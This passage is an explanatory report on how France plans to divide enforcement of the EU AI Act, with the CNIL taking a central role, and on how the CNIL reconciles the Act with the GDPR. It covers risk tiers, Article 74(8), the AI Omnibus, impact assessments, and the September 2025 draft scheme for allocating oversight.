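# The CNIL's expected role in enforcing the EU AI Act in France

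## What the AI Act requires of national regulators, and what the CNIL is

The Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL) is France's data protection authority. The French government wants it to supervise much of the country's high-risk artificial intelligence under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). In September 2025 the DGCCRF and DGE (2025), the economy ministry's directorates for consumer protection and for enterprise, published a draft division of the work. It would make the CNIL responsible for AI in employment, education, policing, border control and several other areas. Parliament must approve the plan in a bill, and had not done so when the CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) came out in May 2026. Without a statute, the CNIL cannot order a company to correct or withdraw a high-risk system under the AI Act. It keeps its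 existing powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs all processing of personal data, whether or not AI is involved.

### The CNIL

The French data protection law of 6 January 1978 created the CNIL. It is an independent administrative authority, so it makes its decisions without instructions from a minister. Its college has 18 members: six from the high courts, four from Parliament, five qualified experts, two from the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, and one from the commission on access to administrative documents. In 2025 the CNIL had 303 staff and a budget of €30.2 million.

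Much of the CNIL's work is advisory. The government must consult it on certain draft laws and decrees, and in 2025 it gave 90 opinions on draft texts and handled 1,351 requests for advice. It also inspects organisations on site, online, through hearings or by examining documents, and chooses which to inspect based on complaints, current events and an annual programme. In 2025 it received 20,150 complaints and carried out 323 inspections.

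A separate committee of five college members and a chair, who cannot be the CNIL's president, imposes sanctions. The CNIL reported 83 sanctions for 2025, with fines totalling €486.8 million. Two decisions of 1 September on cookies, against Google (€325 million) and Shein (€150 million), account for nearly all of that total, and the other fines came to less than €12 million. The CNIL can clearly act against very large companies, but its artificial intelligence department, created in 2023, has only six people.

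### Risk tiers and the logic of product safety

Under the AI Act, the duties attached to an AI system depend on the risk it poses. In the CNIL's *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024), a set of questions and answers for the public, the regulator distinguished four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act prohibits a short list of practices, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the building of face databases by untargeted scraping of images.
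- **High risk.** These systems may go on the market, but only after a conformity assessment and with technical documentation and risk management in place. Some are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I of the Act), others because of their use in one of eight sensitive areas, such as recruitment or policing (Annex III).
- **Transparency risk.** Chatbots and systems that generate content carry duties of disclosure.
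- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no specific duty for the remaining systems, which the European Commission believes to be the vast majority.

Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its own activities, has fewer duties.

The AI Act is a product-safety law. The provider checks its system against set requirements, often using technical standards, and then declares that it conforms. A public authority can later check that declaration and have a faulty system withdrawn or recalled. Data protection law instead regulates an organisation's conduct, applying general principles to whatever it does with people's data, using any technology. It also requires the organisation to be able to prove that it complies.

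If a university used software to watch students for cheating during an exam, an inspector under the AI Act would want the vendor's technical file, test results and account of the system's errors, while an inspector under the GDPR would ask the university why it films its students, what it has told them and how long it keeps the recordings. Marie-Laure Denis, the CNIL's president, wrote in the annual report that her staff are used to guidance, inspections and sanctions, but that market surveillance puts them in a different role. She described adapting to that role as one of the CNIL's two main short-term challenges.

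### The authorities a member state must name

Article 70 requires each member state to designate at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority (current wording reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

A market surveillance authority checks AI systems against the Act and can order corrections and withdrawals and impose fines. It has full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it, where its tasks require it. It can obtain source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess conformity, and has exhausted the other tests or found them insufficient. Anyone who suspects an infringement may complain to the authority, and the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* describes these complaints as essential to effective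 enforcement.

A notifying authority approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess certain AI systems before sale, but does not inspect the systems itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by such a body. For the other uses, the provider assesses its own system, so the market surveillance authority is the main external check.

If a state names several market surveillance authorities, it must make one of them the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. Article 77 also lets fundamental-rights authorities, which are existing public bodies, obtain documentation on high-risk systems to protect rights such as non-discrimination. France has already named the CNIL as one of these authorities.

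The Act also requires the authorities to be independent and impartial, and the state to give them enough permanent staff with knowledge of AI, personal data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety standards. A department of six could hardly meet that requirement across several sectors, and Denis wrote that it will have to grow.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their national authorities, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings against those that failed to do so. Few met the deadline. In April 2026, the European Commission's list of single points of contact named bodies for eight of the 27 states, three of which were still awaiting final adoption at home. The entry for France was blank. Only Luxembourg had put forward its data protection authority.

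### What Article 74(8) reserves for data protection authorities

Member states may generally organise supervision as they like, but Article 74 limits their options for some systems. The strictest rule, in paragraph 8, covers AI that the state uses to exercise power over individuals and AI that could affect elections.

| High-risk systems | Whom the state must designate |
|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), when used for law enforcement, border management, justice or democracy | A data protection authority, or a body that meets equivalent conditions |
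| Law enforcement; migration, asylum and borders; justice and democratic processes (points 6, 7 and 8) | A data protection authority, or a body that meets equivalent conditions |
| Biometrics in other settings | Free choice |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (points 2 to 5) | Free choice, apart from the rule on finance below |
| Systems directly connected with the services of regulated financial institutions | The financial supervisor, unless the state names another authority and ensures coordination |
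| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as toys and medical devices | The existing product authority, with a similar exception |

The biometric rule in paragraph 8 does not cover every high-risk use. Emotion recognition is high-risk whether police use it on suspects or a shop uses it on customers, but the rule covers only the police use. A state could assign oversight of the shop's use to its consumer regulator.

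Paragraph 8 also allows a state to give the work to a body other than a data protection authority, provided that it designates that body under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Those articles cover the independence of supervisory authorities and the appointment of their members. A directorate inside a ministry, such as the DGCCRF, would have difficulty meeting these conditions, though an independent regulator might be able to.

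Paragraph 8 also bars market surveillance from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity. The draft by the DGCCRF and DGE therefore leaves oversight of systems used by judicial authorities to France's highest courts.

In 2024 the CNIL wrote that Article 74 mentions data protection authorities for "a large number of high-risk AI systems". The article reserves for them three of the eight areas in Annex III in full and a fourth in part, but not employment or education. If the CNIL supervises recruitment software or exam monitoring, it will be because France chose to give it that role, and a different government could choose another authority without breaching the AI Act.

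In 2025, supporters of an amendment in the Assemblée nationale argued that the AI Act had already defined part of the CNIL's role, because it specifies when data protection authorities are responsible. They accepted that French law would still have to set out each authority's powers. The plan that followed goes well beyond the European minimum. According to *EU AI Act Implementation*, an early 2026 analysis on AI-Regulation.com, it makes the CNIL responsible for 15 uses of AI, more than any of the other 16 authorities.

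### What belongs to the European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, rather than any national regulator, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models of OpenAI or the French company Mistral AI. These models can serve so many purposes that they do not fit into the Act's risk tiers.

Supervision of systems built on such models has been harder to allocate. The original Act gave the AI Office powers over a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), made this competence exclusive and extended it to cases where the two developers belong to the same corporate group. It also gave the AI Office exclusive competence over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

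Some systems built on a provider's own model are exceptions and remain under national authorities. These are systems related to Annex I products, systems in critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions themselves provide.

The exceptions do not match Article 74(8), and the difference could matter to the CNIL. If a model developer sells the police a profiling tool built on its own model, the police are not the tool's provider. On the wording of the Act, the AI Office would therefore supervise the developer, and the national authority would supervise only the police, as deployer. Systems meant to influence voters are also missing from the exceptions. A start-up that builds recruitment software on another company's model answers to the national authority, but a developer that sells recruitment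 software built on its own model answers to the AI Office, while employers who use it remain under national supervision.

In these cases, a national authority with good reason to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office, through its country's single point of contact, to look into the matter. The AI Office then has four months to announce whether it will act. If a national authority's own investigation is held up because it lacks information about a model, it can also request that information from the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. France will need a designated contact to ask the AI Office to look into a suspected infringement.

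### When the rules apply

The AI Omnibus also changed some of the AI Act's deadlines. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a client alert from the law firm White & Case, EU legislators separated the Omnibus from a wider package of digital reforms and passed it quickly so that the new dates would take effect before 2 August 2026, when many of the high-risk rules were due to start.

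| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, with a delay until 2 December 2026 for the marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI for sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and for child sexual abuse material |
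| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products |

According to the official text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and guidance were late and because of "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities". France contributed to the delay in establishing authorities, as it still had not designated any in early 2026. The postponement gives the French Parliament until December 2027 before the largest part of the CNIL's proposed work begins. But the prohibitions and transparency duties already bind companies and need an authority to enforce them.

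A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A police force could therefore put a high-risk system into service in 2027, leave its design unchanged, and have more than two years after the Annex III rules start before the system has to comply.

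## How the CNIL fits the AI Act together with the GDPR

The delay to the high-risk rules does not affect the GDPR, which already applies to every AI system that processes personal data. On 12 July 2024, the day the AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal, the CNIL published questions and answers on how the two laws fit together. The CNIL holds that the AI Act complements the GDPR rather than replacing it, so a company that complies with one law must still comply with the other.

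The wording of the Act supports this. Under Article 2(7), in the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's site, data protection law applies to any personal data that organisations process in connection with the Act. The Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except in two articles, on correcting bias and on regulatory sandboxes. The CNIL also said that compliance with the AI Act "facilitates, or even prepares" compliance with the GDPR. This bolder claim is about workload and is harder to establish.

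### Four cases

Because the two laws differ in scope, four combinations are possible. The CNIL gave examples of each.

| Which law applies | The CNIL's example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act only | A system that manages a power plant | It is high-risk, but neither its development nor its use requires personal data |
| GDPR only | A system that assigns interests to people for advertising | It uses personal data, but the AI Act sets no requirements for it |
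| Both | A tool that sorts CVs automatically | It is high-risk and works on personal data |
| Neither | A system for simulation in a video game | It carries minimal risk and uses no personal data |

A system can move from one case to another. If the power plant's system began recording which engineer had overridden its recommendations, the GDPR would cover those records. The advertising system would come under the AI Act as well as the GDPR if it exploited people's vulnerabilities in a way that Article 5 prohibits.

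The AI Act and the GDPR overlap heavily. According to the CNIL, almost all general-purpose models come under the GDPR, because developers usually train them on personal data. Many high-risk systems do too, with exceptions such as AI in lifts, agricultural vehicles and critical infrastructure. Most high-risk systems in employment, education and policing, which the government wants the CNIL to supervise, will fall under both laws because those areas all involve data about individuals.

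### Who is responsible under each law

The AI Act places its main duties on providers and deployers. The GDPR places them on the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and on the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. According to the CNIL, a provider is "most often" the controller for the data it uses to develop a system, and a deployer is most often the controller for the data it processes when using the system.

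When a vendor runs its software on its own servers for a client, it is usually the client's processor under the GDPR, though it remains the provider under the AI Act. If it then keeps the client's data to train the software's next version, it becomes a controller for that processing because it is pursuing its own purpose.

Collecting training data raises similar questions. Several organisations may help to build one dataset, and the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) call for a case-by-case analysis of which of them are controllers, joint controllers or processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted the draft in July 2026.

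AI agents make the 2024 mapping even harder to apply, because it works best for a short supply chain with one vendor and one customer. In July 2026 the CNIL and France's AI and Digital Council published a note on systems in which a central agent directs several specialised ones. According to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the GDPR applies in full to these systems, but they scatter a user's data among many agents, and the user may struggle to find out who must answer a request for access or erasure.

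### How one assessment can feed another

Under the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. In it, the controller describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and sets out measures to reduce the risks. The CNIL presumes that providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems need a DPIA.

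The AI Act adds two documents. The provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation, including details of how the system was tested. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and organisations that provide public services, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The FRIA covers the system's possible effects on all fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

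According to the CNIL, a deployer can draw on the provider's documentation for its DPIA, and when preparing its FRIA it can rely on a DPIA the provider has already done. The CNIL accepts a single document for both assessments. The AI Omnibus has since made this reuse more explicit. A deployer may refer to its DPIA in the FRIA or copy in the relevant parts, and the AI Office must produce a questionnaire template to make this easier.

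Many companies will have nothing to merge, since a private employer will often need only a DPIA. EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė told a conference in 2026 that an organisation that needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA too, but that the reverse is not necessarily true, according to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

The provider's declaration of conformity under the AI Act also connects the two laws. As the CNIL pointed out, the declaration must cover the system's compliance with the GDPR, so a provider that has ignored data protection cannot truthfully complete it.

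### Where the AI Act changes data protection rules

The CNIL identified three points on which the AI Act alters or extends data protection law. Article 2(7) of the Act lists two of them, and the CNIL added police use of real-time biometric identification.

Article 5 of the AI Act generally bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, for instance through cameras that match passers-by against a watchlist. It allows a few narrow exceptions, such as searching for a kidnapping victim. According to the CNIL, the Act's conditions for these uses replace certain data protection rules. The AI Omnibus did not amend this rule.

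The AI Omnibus changed the rules on using sensitive data to test AI systems for bias. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. This makes it difficult to test an AI system for discrimination, because a developer can hardly tell whether the system treats disabled people worse without knowing who in the test data is disabled. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose. The Omnibus replaced that paragraph with a broader rule in a new Article 4a.

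A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data under Article 4a only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. It must limit reuse, control and document access, and apply state-of-the-art security. It may not pass the data to other parties or let them access it. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed the data. The GDPR's conditions also apply.

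The same permission now extends to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias is likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The legislators gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits and licences. They described bias correction as a substantial public interest, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for using sensitive data. Article 4a already applies because it is one of the Act's general provisions, whereas Article 10 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

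In a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions) supported the general aim of the Commission's proposal. But they had substantive concerns about measures that could weaken fundamental rights, according to *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith.

The CNIL's last point is about regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision before selling them. The GDPR restricts reusing personal data for new purposes, but Article 59 of the AI Act lets sandbox participants reuse such data, even sensitive data, to develop systems of significant public interest, for example in health care. The authority in charge of the sandbox must consult the CNIL beforehand.

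The AI Omnibus left Article 59 in place but gave member states until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox, a year after the original deadline. It also allowed the AI Office to run one at EU level. National authorities must involve data protection authorities in supervising any sandbox project that processes personal data. The CNIL will therefore help supervise such projects in France even if Parliament puts another body in charge of the sandboxes.

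### A recruiter buys a CV-sorting tool

Suppose a software company trains a tool on past job applications and sells it to a recruitment firm, which uses it to rank candidates. The software company is the provider under the AI Act and normally the controller for the training data under the GDPR. The recruitment firm is the deployer under the AI Act and the controller for the CVs it receives under the GDPR.

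| Who owes the duty, and to whom | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor to the authorities | Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | DPIA on the development of the tool |
| Vendor to the recruiter | Instructions for use, with information on accuracy and known limits | A processor contract, if the vendor runs the tool for the recruiter |
| Vendor to people whose CVs it used for training | No general duty to inform them | Information about the use of their data; rights such as access and objection |
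| Recruiter to candidates | Notice that a high-risk system helps to decide about them | Information on purposes and retention; access to their data; safeguards against fully automated decisions |
| Recruiter to the authorities | Logs and cooperation; a FRIA if it is a public body | DPIA on the use of the tool |

The GDPR duties bind both companies now, and most of those under the AI Act will follow in December 2027.

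The vendor's documentation saves the recruiter the most work. To complete its DPIA, the recruiter needs to know what the tool measures, how often it makes mistakes and whether it performs worse for some groups, and only the vendor can readily supply this information. But the vendor cannot know how long the recruiter keeps CVs or whether its staff ever question the ranking, so the recruiter must write that part. If the buyer were a public hospital, it would also have to complete a FRIA and could put both assessments in one file. A single notice to candidates could also satisfy both laws if it contained everything the GDPR requires.

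Bias is harder to handle. If the recruiter suspects that the tool marks down women, it can investigate under the GDPR's ordinary rules, because sex is not a sensitive category of data. To investigate bias against disabled candidates, it would need Article 4a or another exception, because disability is a sensitive category. It could then test the tool on its own candidates, but as the article is worded, it could send only the result to the vendor, not the candidates' health data, even though the vendor is the company that can retrain the model. It is also unclear whether a contractor that runs the test for the recruiter counts as one of the "other parties" that may not see the data.

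Data protection authorities will examine such tools without waiting for the AI Act. According to the CNIL's *Actualité du CEPD*, on 10 November 2026 the EDPB chose AI in recruitment as the theme of its sixth coordinated action, in which national authorities examine the same subject in parallel.

### Where the two laws duplicate or conflict

The CNIL's claim that the two regulations complement each other is legally sound. The objections concern what happens when a company tries to follow both. Fazlioglu (2026) mapped the two laws for the IAPP in *EU AI Act* and identified nine areas where they meet, including human oversight, security and enforcement. She found "tension and inconsistency" in some cases, which she attributed to the laws' different foundations in product safety and fundamental rights.

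*AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides by Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, describes three tensions between the two laws, all of which affect the CV tool. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need, but the vendor can test its tool on more kinds of candidates if it has more CVs. The GDPR also ties data to the purpose for which a company collected it, and candidates sent in those CVs to get a job, not to train software. The third tension is that the GDPR gives rights to individuals, while the AI Act mostly governs the system as a whole, which can perform well across thousands of applications and still be wrong about one candidate.

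Duties that look alike may have different aims. According to Roccia, Stephan Geering, a compliance officer at the education technology company Blackboard, objected that transparency under the GDPR allows people to exercise their rights, while in the AI context it can help to build trust in the technology. He also said of the new bias rules that "the balance isn't quite right yet". Pažereckaitė defended the overlap, saying that meeting the AI Act's transparency requirements can help with some of the GDPR's accountability requirements.

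EU legislators have acknowledged part of the problem. In the recitals to the AI Omnibus, they wrote that the compliance burden was heavier than expected. They attributed this to the delays that also led them to postpone the high-risk rules, not to the GDPR. They also called on authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations when supervising AI.

The CNIL treats compliance with the AI Act and the GDPR as one exercise. In a June 2026 interview, Nacera Bekhat, its head of economic affairs, said the regulator would prioritise guidance for companies facing overlapping requirements and warned that handling the two laws separately could create an unnecessary burden (Figueiredo, 2026, *GDPR-AI Act interplay is key priority for French digital regulator*).

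A joint file is a good answer to the complaint about duplication, because the recruiter would only have to describe the tool once. It would help less with conflicts of substance, because it would not settle how many old CVs the vendor may keep for testing. For that, companies need the authorities responsible for each law to agree on an interpretation. The AI Omnibus partly addresses this by requiring AI authorities to consult other regulators, as appropriate, before giving advice in areas that other EU laws cover.

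### Guidance published and still to come

The CNIL's 2026 programme covered both the GDPR and certain provisions of the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*, the regulator planned to finish its work on AI in the workplace and in health care, including the risk of bias, and to examine tools that transcribe and analyse calls and video meetings. It also planned to clarify how the GDPR applies to AI models that are not anonymous, meaning models from which someone could recover personal data. The CNIL could change this indicative programme during the year.

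In November 2026, the CNIL published *IA en contexte de soins*, a guide it wrote with the health authority HAS for professionals and organisations that use AI in patient care. Most of them are deployers, who face questions about patients' data rights and the safety of the system at the same time.

The CNIL alone cannot settle the meaning of either EU law, so the EDPB is preparing joint guidelines on the AI Act and data protection law with the Commission's AI Office, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* page. Slides by Pažereckaitė and colleagues list topics including transparency, the two impact assessments, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and AI decision-making. Roccia reported that the guidelines could allow companies to cover a DPIA and a FRIA in one document, as the CNIL has allowed since 2024.

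The guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact have been delayed repeatedly. In November 2025, the head of the EDPS expected them early the next year (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By March 2026, an EU official was promising only a draft for consultation "in the coming months" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). In August, Norton Rose Fulbright gave the end of 2026 as the publication date. The guidelines do not appear to be out yet. Pliauškaitė's review of November's EU digital policy, *Notes from the IAPP Europe* (3 December 2026), does not mention them.

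The GDPR itself may change soon after they appear, because a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, is still going through the EU legislative process. According to Pažereckaitė and colleagues, it would let AI developers rely on their legitimate interests to process personal data if people had an unconditional right to opt out. It would also let a company justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which might make it easier for a recruiter to let the CV tool reject candidates on its own.

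## How the CNIL sought the role and how the government divided the work

The GDPR and the AI Act often apply to the same system, which is an obvious reason to have one regulator enforce both. The EDPB argued for this in June 2021, while the AI Act was still a proposal. The idea gained official backing in France a year later, and the CNIL then spent three years preparing for the role and asking for it. In September 2025 the government proposed to give the CNIL most of the supervision it wanted, but to leave coordination of all the authorities with the economy ministry.

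### The bid

In August 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, published a study on AI in public services that the Prime Minister had requested. The Conseil d'État (2022) recommended transforming the CNIL into the national authority for regulating AI systems, especially those of public bodies. It wanted a single institution to be responsible for both fundamental rights and innovation. The Conseil d'État's English summary, *Turning to artificial intelligence for better public service*, called fears of mass surveillance and manipulation largely exaggerated and urged the state to adopt AI more ambitiously.

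The CNIL acted on this quickly, creating a five-person AI department in January 2023 whose tasks included preparing for the AI Act. In its announcement, the CNIL (2023) cited the Conseil d'État's recommendation and its own earlier work on "augmented" cameras in public spaces, facial recognition and software that the tax authorities use to target fraud. It followed in May with an action plan covering research into how AI systems work, guidance for developers, support for innovative companies, and audits. The CNIL could do all of this under its existing powers, so it could build expertise before anyone had decided who would enforce the AI Act.

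Marie-Laure Denis set out the CNIL's position in January 2024, when she was seeking a second term as its president. Her written answers to members of the Assemblée nationale described three possible roles (Denis, 2024, *Audition de Mme Marie-Laure Denis en vue de sa nomination*). The CNIL would certainly apply the GDPR to AI. It might also coordinate the other authorities as the single point of contact, and it might supervise some high-risk systems, notably biometrics and those used for core state functions such as policing. She left the decision to the government, but pointed out that a Senate committee and the Défenseure des droits, France's ombudswoman for rights, had also supported a central role for the CNIL.

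Denis also pointed to the Netherlands, where the data protection authority hosts a department, separate from GDPR supervision, that coordinates the oversight of algorithms. A similar arrangement would let the CNIL coordinate AI oversight without treating every AI question as a data protection question.

A month later, two members of the Assemblée nationale, Pradal and Rambaud (2024), went further in *Rapport d'information sur les défis de l'intelligence artificielle générative*, proposing to turn the CNIL into a High Authority for data protection and the control of generative AI, with many more technical experts. They argued that personal data matters at every stage of generative AI, from training to output, and that only the CNIL had the expertise to assess whether models comply with the GDPR. This argument did little to settle who should enforce the AI Act, because the CNIL would keep its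 GDPR powers in any case. Moreover, under the final Act, the European AI Office supervises the general-purpose models behind most generative AI.

According to the CNIL's July 2024 notice *AI Act*, the EDPB, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, recommended that member states put those authorities in charge of the systems listed in Article 74(8) and of other high-risk systems likely to affect people's rights. It also recommended making the authorities the single points of contact.

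France took another year to respond. Clyde & Co's May 2025 guide, *Preparing for enforcement*, reported that France had not announced any authority and that the CNIL was advocating its own designation. A comparative study on AI-Regulation.com, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, attributed the French delay to reported difficulties in dividing powers between the authorities.

### The arguments for one regulator or several

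Supporters of the CNIL cited its independence, its experience and the overlap between the two laws. Pradal and Rambaud wrote that the state usually entrusts this kind of regulation to independent authorities, and that the CNIL had experience investigating complaints and imposing sanctions. Denis emphasised its experience with AI and its long history of working with sector regulators. The EDPB said the two laws would be easier to apply together if the same authority enforced both. The case for independence is strongest for police and border systems, where the state is supervising itself.

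The main alternative came from the economy ministry's advisers. De Mercey and Ravier (2023), in *Gouvernance et coordination des instances nationales de régulation du numérique*, concluded that AI had no natural lead regulator. Supervisors would need to understand data processing, robustness, security, law and economics, and no existing body had all these skills. They considered sector regulators indispensable, as in cybersecurity, but warned that involving dozens of authorities could fragment regulation severely. They suggested a single entry point for companies, and either a new authority or a forum to coordinate the existing ones.

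De Mercey and Ravier also wrote that developing AI remained the central objective. The CNIL and Arcep, the telecoms regulator, both wanted to supervise companies that act as intermediaries for data sharing. After interviews, particularly with business representatives, the two advisers judged Arcep better placed to encourage innovation and competition. This suggests they were concerned that the CNIL might hold back innovation, though they did not accuse it of doing so.

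Pradal and Rambaud shared some of this concern and wanted a more flexible reading of the GDPR so that developers could train models in Europe. They still preferred the CNIL and praised its practical help to developers. The economic objection is therefore more an argument about how the CNIL should do the job than a reason to exclude it.

Others wanted a dedicated body or opposed centralisation. In January 2024 the Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes (CSNP), a body of members of Parliament and outside experts, recommended an independent authority in charge of AI but did not name the CNIL (CSNP, 2024). The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025) argued that a single agency for all digital regulation would not suit France, because each regulator knows its own sector and companies are used to dealing with it. This argument is particularly strong for regulated products, because authorities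 already check their safety. Denis had acknowledged that the authorities for medical devices, toys and lifts were largely known.

### The September 2025 scheme

The government chose to use existing authorities. *France eyes decentralized EU AI Act enforcement in draft national law* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described the result as a decentralised system with a prominent role for the CNIL. The table shows which authority would supervise what if Parliament adopted the scheme.

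| Part of the AI Act | Practice or area | Proposed authority |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty | DGCCRF and Arcom |
| | Social scoring | DGCCRF and CNIL |
| | Predicting that an individual will commit a crime | CNIL |
| | Building face databases by untargeted scraping | CNIL |
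| | Inferring emotions at work or in education | CNIL |
| | Biometric categorisation to infer race, opinions or beliefs | CNIL |
| | Real-time remote biometric identification for policing | CNIL |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Biometrics | CNIL |
| | Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials in two ministries |
| | Education and vocational training | CNIL for education; DGCCRF for vocational training |
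| | Employment and management of workers | CNIL |
| | Essential private and public services | ACPR for financial institutions' financial services; CNIL for the rest |
| | Law enforcement | CNIL |
| | Border control | CNIL |
| | Justice | The highest courts for systems that judicial authorities use; CNIL for others |
| | Democratic processes | CNIL and Arcom |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, synthetic content and deepfakes | DGCCRF and Arcom |
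| | Generated text on matters of public interest | Arcom |
| | Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| Regulated products (Annex I) | Toys, machinery, lifts, medical devices and others | Mostly the existing product authorities |

The CNIL would be the only authority for five of the eight prohibited practices. All five involve biometrics, emotions or predictions about crime. Cases of manipulation would go to the DGCCRF, which already pursues unfair commercial practices, and to Arcom, which regulates broadcasting and online platforms. For example, the CNIL would handle a case against an employer that used cameras to detect bored staff, while the DGCCRF or Arcom would handle one against a shopping app that exploited the confusion of elderly customers.

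The government's plan splits some high-risk areas between authorities. The CNIL would supervise software that grades school pupils, while the DGCCRF would supervise software that selects applicants for a vocational course. The ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers, would check their systems for assessing borrowers and pricing life or health insurance. The CNIL would supervise systems used in the other essential services, such as those that decide who qualifies for public benefits. In the justice sector, it would supervise tools used in private dispute resolution, but not those used by judges.

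Two independent authorities would oversee AI used to influence voters, since it may both profile individuals and spread content. Two government ministries would oversee AI in critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *AI regulation distribution of responsibilities between French national authorities* identifies them as the ministry for the economy and finance and the ministry for territorial planning and ecological transition.

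For regulated products, the scheme mostly follows existing safety supervision. The DGCCRF would check toys and share responsibility for medical devices with ANSM, the medicines and health products agency. Other bodies would cover lifts, pressure equipment, boats and radio equipment. The CNIL would not supervise these products under the AI Act, though the GDPR would still apply to a connected toy that recorded children's voices.

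Of the 17 authorities, the CNIL would oversee 15 uses of AI, the DGCCRF 14 and Arcom seven, according to *EU AI Act Implementation*. Most of the others would oversee between one and three. The CNIL would be the sole authority for ten of its 15 uses, while the DGCCRF, half of whose uses are product categories, would share almost all of its 14 with at least one other authority.

The scheme also needs updating. It predates the AI Omnibus and so assigns no authority to the prohibitions that the Omnibus added.

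### What France chose for itself

Article 74(8) explains only about a third of the CNIL's list. France could have given ten of the 15 uses on the list to another authority: six prohibited practices, one transparency duty, and high-risk systems in education, employment and essential services. France also chose the CNIL for biometrics in private settings such as shops.

Arcom's share of the oversight of election systems falls under Article 74(8), which reserves this field for authorities that meet specific conditions. Arcom is an independent public authority, but France would still have to ensure that it meets those conditions.

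The argument about overlapping laws largely prevailed in employment and education, and the argument for sector knowledge in finance and regulated products.

### Is the scheme too complex?

The law firm Goodwin warned that 17 authorities could interpret the same rules differently. Its *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) says companies active in several sectors would face the greatest difficulty. Goodwin also saw an advantage in using authorities that already know their industries. *EU AI Act Implementation* similarly says that the scheme creates no new authority, so most companies would deal with their usual regulators.

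That reply works well for a specialised company. A lift manufacturer would deal with the authority that already oversees lift safety, and a company that sells only recruitment software would deal with the CNIL under both the AI Act and the GDPR. A bank would have a harder time, because the ACPR would supervise its credit scoring, the CNIL its recruitment software, and the DGCCRF and Arcom its customer chatbot. The bank may already know all these authorities, but it would still need them to agree on what a term such as "human oversight" means.

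A single AI regulator would add another authority without removing the problem, because the bank would still answer to the ACPR for its lending and to the CNIL for its use of personal data. The more serious weakness is that the published chart often names two authorities without dividing the work between them. A company accused of manipulating users through a chatbot could not tell from the chart whether the DGCCRF or Arcom would investigate.

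### Who would coordinate the authorities

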